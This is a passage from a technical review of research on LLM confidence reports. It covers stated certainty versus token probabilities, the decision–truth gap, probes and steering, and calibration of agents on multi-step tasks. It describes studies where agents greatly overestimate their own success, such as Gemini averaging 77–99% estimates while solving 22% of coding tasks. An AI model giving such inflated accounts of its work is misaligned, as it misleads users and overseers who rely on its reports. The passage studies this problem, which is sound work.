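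This effect is very large, but interpreting it depends on how the researchers built the steering pattern. They ranked trials by how far the probability of the model's best answer exceeded the probability of declining, and took the difference in activity between the top and the bottom of the ranking. The pattern therefore separates answering from declining as well as confident from unconfident, so we would expect steering with it to change how often the model declined.

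The researchers tried to separate a change in confidence from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the fifth option, declining to answer, to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule. But the model always output its most probable option, so moving probability from declining to answering would make it decline less often almost by definition. The 67% is therefore weak evidence about what the steered state represents.

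When steering made the model decline two-thirds of the questions, it was right on 59.2% of the rest, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93% of them. If it had first declined the questions it would have answered wrongly, its accuracy would have risen by far more than 5.5 points. Whatever state the steering changed strongly affected whether the model answered but was only weakly related to whether it was right.

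The study found a similar pattern in stated certainty without any steering. The researchers collected stated certainty and token-probability confidence from Gemma, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen before telling the models they could decline to answer. Stated certainty was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models it helped predict which questions the model would later decline, even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence and question difficulty. Stated certainty evidently contained information that mattered for the choice to decline but had little to do with correctness.

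### The decision–truth gap

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) measures this directly. A model answers a question and, in a separate request, states how likely its answer is to be correct. Neither request mentions a later decision. The model then sees its answer again and chooses either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user will see it, or to abstain by saying "I don't know".

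We can now ask how well the same stated certainty predicts two different things, whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it. The *decision–truth gap* is the difference between the two:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to has higher certainty than a randomly chosen one it abstained from. A gap of 0 means certainty predicts the choice to commit or abstain as well as it predicts whether the answer is correct, and a positive gap means it predicts the choice better.

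Kumaran used two question sets to test four models that answered directly, and four question sets to test four models that reasoned first. The table counts each pairing of a model with a question set separately.

| Signal | Models | Median gap | Pairings with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty, as a labelled class | Four that answered directly | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Stated certainty, from 0 to 100 | The same four | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
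| Token-probability confidence | The same four | +0.02 | 2 of 8 |
| Stated certainty, as a labelled class | Four that reasoned first | +0.16 | 14 of 16 |
| Token-probability confidence | Two that reasoned first | −0.03 | At most 2 of 7 |

One pairing is missing from the second row because the model stated 100 on more than 98% of the questions.

The wording of the choice did not cause the gap. The standard prompt urged caution, and when Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o abstained from 35% of one set of questions instead of 72%, but the gaps for stated certainty remained about as large. The token-probability results are less reliable for the reasoning models, because by the time these models answer, they often assign nearly all the probability to one option.

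An honest estimate of correctness can produce a positive gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that stated certainty reflects something else. Suppose agent H states 90% on 50 answers and gets 45 right, and states 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. H commits to an answer when its certainty is above 75% and abstains otherwise. Its certainty predicts its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right. The gap is 0.30, larger than any median in the table, even though H's certainty reflects only its chance of being right.

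### What remains after removing the evidence for the answer

Kumaran addresses this problem with a second analysis based on token-probability confidence, which was the best available guide to correctness in the models that answered directly. For each pairing of model and question set, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated certainty from token-probability confidence. The *residual* is the model's stated certainty minus the line's prediction. If the line predicts a stated certainty of 80% for answers with a token-probability confidence of 0.7, and the model states 95% for one of them, that answer has a residual of +15 points.

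Kumaran argues that if stated certainty is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor the choice. If stated certainty also contains a separate readiness to commit, the residual should predict the choice but not correctness.

The results matched the second prediction. The residual from the labelled classes predicted abstention in all eight pairings, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, or about chance. When Kumaran instead removed stated certainty from token-probability confidence, what remained predicted both, with a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. Also controlling for the difficulty of each question, which was possible for one of the question sets, made almost no difference. Kumaran concludes that stated certainty is best understood as a report of how ready the model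 is to stand by its answer.

The analysis shows that the extra information in these reports has little to do with whether the answer is right. But it gives weaker support for a separate readiness to commit. In the simple account that Kumaran wants to rule out, the model abstains when its *stated certainty* falls below a threshold. Any error in the stated certainty would then also affect the choice, so the residual should predict the choice even if it contains only error.

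Suppose agent H overrates its knowledge of tennis. It states 90% confidence on tennis questions and commits to its answers, but only 60% of them are right. Its token probabilities on these questions are no higher than on other questions it gets right 60% of the time. Its residuals will therefore be high on tennis questions, and they will predict that H commits but not that it is right. This is the pattern Kumaran found, but in H it comes from a mistaken estimate of its chances of being right, not from a separate readiness to commit.

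The residual analysis therefore rules out the simple account only if the errors in a model's report don't also influence its choice. In these experiments they easily could, because the model rereads its question and answer both when it states its certainty and when it makes its choice, and it may misjudge the answer in the same way both times. Token-probability confidence comes from when the model first picks its answer, so it won't necessarily share the mistake.

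Kumaran also points out that in several pairings, answers with unusually high stated certainty were slightly *less* likely to be right. This is good evidence that the residual doesn't reflect signs of correctness that the token probabilities missed. But it doesn't count against a persistent misjudgment, which could well lead to high certainty about answers that are mostly wrong.

### Signs of the decision inside the model

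Kumaran also recorded Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it answered, before asking it to commit or abstain. One probe trained on this activity predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Results were similar in Gemma 3 27B, at 0.95 and 0.64.

So the model's later decision is largely predictable from its state as soon as it has an answer. A probe at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted the decision much less well (0.68), which suggests that the state isn't simply a reaction to the question. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model hadn't yet seen the options at that point.

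These results leave the same two explanations open. If the model commits whenever its estimate of its chances is high enough, its activity should predict the choice better than it predicts the truth, as with agent H. Along the first probe's pattern, however, the trials fell into two clusters instead of spreading out evenly, which favours a readiness to commit. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. This looks more like a decision already made than an estimate that varies by degrees. But Kumaran chose the pattern because it separated the two choices, which tends to exaggerate any clustering.

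Kumaran then used steering to connect stated certainty with the choice. The steering pattern came from the difference between trials with high and low stated certainty, minus the part it shared with the pattern for token-probability confidence. In the earlier abstention study, the pattern was built from the probability of declining. Steering Gemma 4 towards low certainty with the new pattern made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high certainty had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained even without steering.

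This is the best evidence in the three studies that what is specific to a model's *stated* certainty also influences what it does. It comes from one model and 200 test questions, and Kumaran could not repeat the result in Gemma 3, where the two patterns were too similar to separate. Kumaran claims that the report and the choice draw on the same internal state, but not that the report causes the choice, since the model makes them in separate requests.

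### A real state under the wrong description

It is easy to confuse whether an internal state produces a certainty report with whether the report describes that state. A car's fuel gauge may have a working sensor in the tank and still move mostly with the slope of the road. Such a gauge isn't just imitating other gauges, but a driver who relied on it could run out of fuel.

Gemma's certainty reports may be similar. The steering and transplant experiments are strong evidence that the reports depend on a state that varies from one answer to the next, so they aren't merely phrases the model repeats because people say them. But the prompts asked how likely the answer was to be correct. If the state is mainly a readiness to commit to an answer, the reports describe it wrongly. If it is an often mistaken estimate of correctness, the reports describe it accurately. Either way, people who treat a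 stated 90% as a 90% chance of being right will often be misled.

Readiness to commit can also produce a positive result on the basic test. In every pairing that Kumaran studied, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. On one set, GPT-4o abstained from 65% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. So an agent that reported only its readiness to commit would still state more certainty, on average, when it was right. We can't tell from an AUROC modestly above 0.5 whether an agent is reporting how likely it is to be right or how ready it is to commit.

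A tester could try to separate an estimate of correctness from readiness to commit by changing the penalty for mistakes. The penalty doesn't affect the chance that an answer is correct, but a sensible agent should be less ready to commit to an answer when the penalty is larger. The tester would keep each answer fixed, tell the agent in one condition that a mistake loses one point and in another that it loses ten, and ask each time how likely the answer is to be correct. If the agent abstains more often under the larger penalty but states the same certainty, its report is probably an estimate of correctness, whether good or bad. If its stated certainty also falls, the report at least partly reflects readiness to commit. The two abstention studies can't settle this, because both collected stated certainty before telling the models about any choice or penalty.

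## Testing agents on long tasks

The tests so far evaluate one answer at a time. Many agents work on a task for dozens of steps, searching the web, running commands or editing files, and their users want to know how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. The basic test still applies, with a *run* (one attempt at a task from start to finish) in place of the answer. But the agent could state its certainty at many points in a run, and it is easy to combine these reports into a misleading score.

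### What changes over many steps

A tester usually learns whether a run succeeded only when it ends, but has to define success beforehand. Some users want a coding agent to write clean, well-documented code, while others only want code that works. The prompts in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) therefore define success for each kind of task, so that the model doesn't have to guess. If the agent and the grader use different definitions, the agent can look overconfident merely because its stated certainty was about meeting a different standard.

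*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes three further difficulties. An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can spoil everything that follows. Tools can also fail or return bad data, no matter how much the model knows. And the decisive mistake may be in the middle of the run, so checking only the last step would miss it.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the run. The run will succeed only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If the agent states 98% certainty about each step, it is perfectly calibrated, but it would be badly overconfident if it stated 98% for the whole run. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so this calculation doesn't fit them exactly, but the tester still has to make clear whether the agent should estimate its chance of success on each step or on the whole run.

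As with single questions, the tester can ask the agent to state its certainty before or after the work. On a long task, the tester can also ask during the work, when the agent can draw on how the run has gone so far.

### Forecasts, progress checks and reviews

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that require changes to existing software, averaging 107 lines across four files. After one agent had done the work, a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. For the forecast, the second agent could read the task and the code but not run anything. For the progress checks, it saw the first quarter, half and three-quarters of the run's steps. For the review, it saw the finished change, or patch.

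| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate in review | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, review | AUROC, review that looks for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but its estimates averaged 77% in review and 99% in the forecast, so its forecasts could hardly vary from task to task.

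For each model, the forecast separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary review did, although the reviewing agent had more information. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks. GPT's interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the forecast and 0.46 to 0.70 for the review, so neither score is clearly above chance.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewing agent. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting might be hard to find. The reviewing agent saw a neat-looking patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed. If this explanation is right, the forecasts did better because they relied on a question cue, how hard the task looked.

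The progress checks show that falling certainty isn't necessarily a sign of self-knowledge. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. Between the first check and the halfway point, its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 because the lower estimates were closer to its true success rate, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its estimates dropped slightly more on runs that eventually succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points).

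Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. ECE could have fallen because the agent found real faults and became less certain about the patches that had them, or because the instruction made it more pessimistic about every patch.

GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so it only became more pessimistic. Rescaling its original estimates to fit the results would have reduced ECE to 0.01 without a search for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These two models may have found real faults, but with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance.

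The study has a more basic limitation as a test for mimicry, because the agent that gave the estimate had not done the work. If the first agent had wavered between two fixes, the reviewing agent could learn this only from traces in the code. The results therefore show how well a model judges the work of another copy of itself, not whether an agent can report a signal from its own processing during the work.

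### When the working agent reports its own certainty

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages, stating their certainty from 0 to 100 at every step. Stated certainty had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step, but only 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

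Li and colleagues think early certainty is uninformative because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one question set, 87% of runs included at least one such switch. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched, with 70% certainty, for headmasters who became ambassadors, then changed approach twice before finding the right man. The 70% was about a partial search that the agent later gave up, so it was a poor guide to whether the run would succeed.

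To check this, Li and colleagues looked at the steps around the last switch in each run. Certainty was almost unrelated to success before the switch, and the relationship grew stronger afterwards. But the steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, so this comparison alone can't show that switching caused the change.

Some support comes from tasks where agents switch less often. Three of the models worked at a command line, where their actions change files and so limit what they can do next. Their AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

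These final scores are much higher than those from Kaddour and colleagues' reviews, even on the command-line tasks. The working agents could draw on everything they had done and often see whether a command had worked or a page matched the question. Their certainty was still too high, averaging 65% at the end of the research runs. Another model that read the same pages could probably also have told a confirmed answer from a guess, so the high AUROC doesn't show that the agents were using an own-state signal.

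### What certainty should mean at each step

If an agent reports its certainty throughout a run, we need to say what each report should be compared with. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gives this target:

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

Here cₜ is the certainty the agent states at step t, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The history hₜ contains the task and everything the agent has done and observed up to that step. At each step, the agent's stated certainty should equal the probability that the run will succeed, given that history.

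The target for the agent's stated certainty is whether it eventually completes the task, not whether its current step is correct. Many tasks have several good routes to the goal, so there may be no single correct next action. This target also allows certainty to change during a run. An agent may rightly say 60% at first and 20% after finding a locked door, even if it later finds the key and succeeds.

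### Why pooling the steps misleads

Labeling every step with the outcome of its run and computing one AUROC over all steps can produce a good score just because failed runs often last longer than successful ones.

Suppose an agent has ten successful runs of 5 steps each and ten failed runs of 10 steps each. In every run, it states 90% certainty in steps 1 to 5 and 50% after that. The successful runs contribute 50 steps at 90%, and the failed runs contribute 50 at 90% and 50 at 50%. Pairing each step from a successful run with each step from a failed run gives 5,000 pairs. In half of them, the step from the successful run has the higher certainty, and the other half are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (2,500 + 1,250) / 5,000 = 0.75.

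But the agent always says 90% during the first five steps, the only ones that both kinds of run share, so its certainty can't help predict which runs will succeed. A counter that gave lower scores to later steps, with no other information, would also have an AUROC of 0.75.

The agent has good reason to lower its certainty after step 5, since in this example every run that lasts longer fails. But anyone who counted the steps could do the same. Hathidara therefore compares the agent with a predictor that uses only the step count, and separates three things that can raise a pooled score: the difficulty of the task, the number of steps taken, and how well the particular attempt is going.

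| AUROC | What it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Task difficulty, step number and the course of the attempt |
| Between tasks | The agent's average certainty on different tasks | Task difficulty |
| Within a task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Step number and the course of the attempt |
| Within a task, at the same step | The same step of successful and failed attempts at the same task | The course of the attempt |

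### Training an agent to foresee failure

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to meet the target. The model worked in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). At each step it chose an action and then stated its certainty that the run would succeed. The reward for its stated certainty was 1 − (c − Y)², which is 1 minus the Brier score for that step.

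In the first experiment, the model trained on recorded runs. Pooled AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. However, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model in the first two environments. After Hathidara removed what this formula could predict, the trained model's certainty still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was near chance. Training had therefore added some information beyond step number and output length, though the WebShop score is based on about 20 successful steps.

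In the second experiment, Hathidara trained the model on its own new attempts, six per task, and tested it on 128 other ALFWorld tasks. The step counter again did better than the untrained agent over all steps, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.74. Hathidara therefore concentrated on the first three steps, where the counter was at chance. On those steps, training with four versions of the reward raised pooled AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control that rewarded only the correct output format reached 0.71.

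Nearly all of this improvement came from telling tasks apart. At the first step, before the environment had responded to any action, pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent did not get measurably better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, and no version of the reward met the criterion Hathidara had set for this in advance.

The training method helps to explain the result. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward favours low certainty at every step, including the first, so the agent learns to recognise tasks it tends to fail. This is useful, but another model trained on the agent's record might recognise them just as well, and the study does not include one for comparison.

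One result from before the training is more relevant to the mimicry question. When Hathidara compared the same step across different attempts at the same task, the untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.63 (interval 0.57 to 0.72). Neither task difficulty nor step number can explain this. But by the later steps the attempts have different histories, and an onlooker might also see that the agent has found the right object in one attempt and is wandering between rooms in another. The comparison also rests on little data, because only 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

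In TextWorld, by contrast, training appeared to improve the within-task comparison during the first three steps, by 0.07 on the tasks that could be compared directly. But the trained agent's overall score was only 0.51, and the control trained on format alone scored 0.52, so we can't credit the gain to the reward for accurate certainty.

Calibration improved much more than discrimination. In ALFWorld, ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning to state low confidence. About 20% of the untrained agent's runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs lasted longer. An agent that said 6% at every step of these runs would have an ECE near zero without distinguishing the runs that succeed from those that fail.

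### Estimates that bypass the agent's report

A tester can also predict success without asking the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu compute 48 features of a run, mostly from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. The features include how those probabilities change from step to step, how they look at the start and end of the run, and the number of steps. A simple formula trained on graded runs converts the features into a probability of success. On short factual questions, the formula's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for stated certainty. On a very hard set of exam questions, it was 0.64, compared with 0.61 for stated certainty.

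Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, use the model's internal activity instead. Their first method averages the activity at the end of each action and trains a probe to predict success from it. Their second measures how far the activity moves between successive stages of a run. They tested three small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of the two methods had a higher AUROC than Zhang, Xiong and Wu's method. The first method's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

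Mammen and colleagues call this "passive introspection", although the researchers examine the model with a probe and the agent reports nothing. They did not include stated certainty in their comparison. They also did not train probes on other models' activity, which Ashuach and colleagues did for single questions, so Mammen and colleagues' probes may partly be measuring how difficult the task is.

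An accurate estimate of this kind therefore doesn't show that the agent's own report is accurate. Suppose an agent states 95% certainty after every run, and all its failed runs are longer than its successful ones. A rule based on the number of steps would separate successful runs from failed ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, while the agent's report would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Before training in Hathidara's first experiment, the concentration of the model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated certainty did in all three environments. In TextWorld, concentration scored 0.67 and stated certainty scored 0.58. After training, the score for stated certainty rose to 0.72, while the score for concentration fell to 0.40, below chance. A tester therefore can't use either signal as a substitute for the other.

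No single method works everywhere. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested five models on tasks that involved software tools, some of them in conversation with a simulated customer. It compared token probabilities, agreement between repeated runs, and the model's own assessment of the finished run. The model's probability that it had succeeded had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on one set of tool-use tasks and 0.23 to 0.66 on airline customer service, though the airline set had only 50 tasks and most models had fewer than 15 successes or fewer than 15 failures.

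The token-probability results also depended heavily on how Bouchard and Chauhan combined scores across steps. For one model on telephone-service tasks, AUROC was 0.73 when they averaged a score over all steps and 0.23 when they used only the first step. A tester who tried many combinations and reported the best would easily overstate how informative the probabilities are.

These methods are still useful for testing an agent's reports. A method that uses only the visible record of a run can serve as an outside predictor. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), for example, uses what an observer can see to predict whether web agents will fail. The tester can give such a predictor the same history as the agent and compare attempts at the same task at the same step. The tester can then check, as with single questions, whether the agent's stated certainty improves the forecast.
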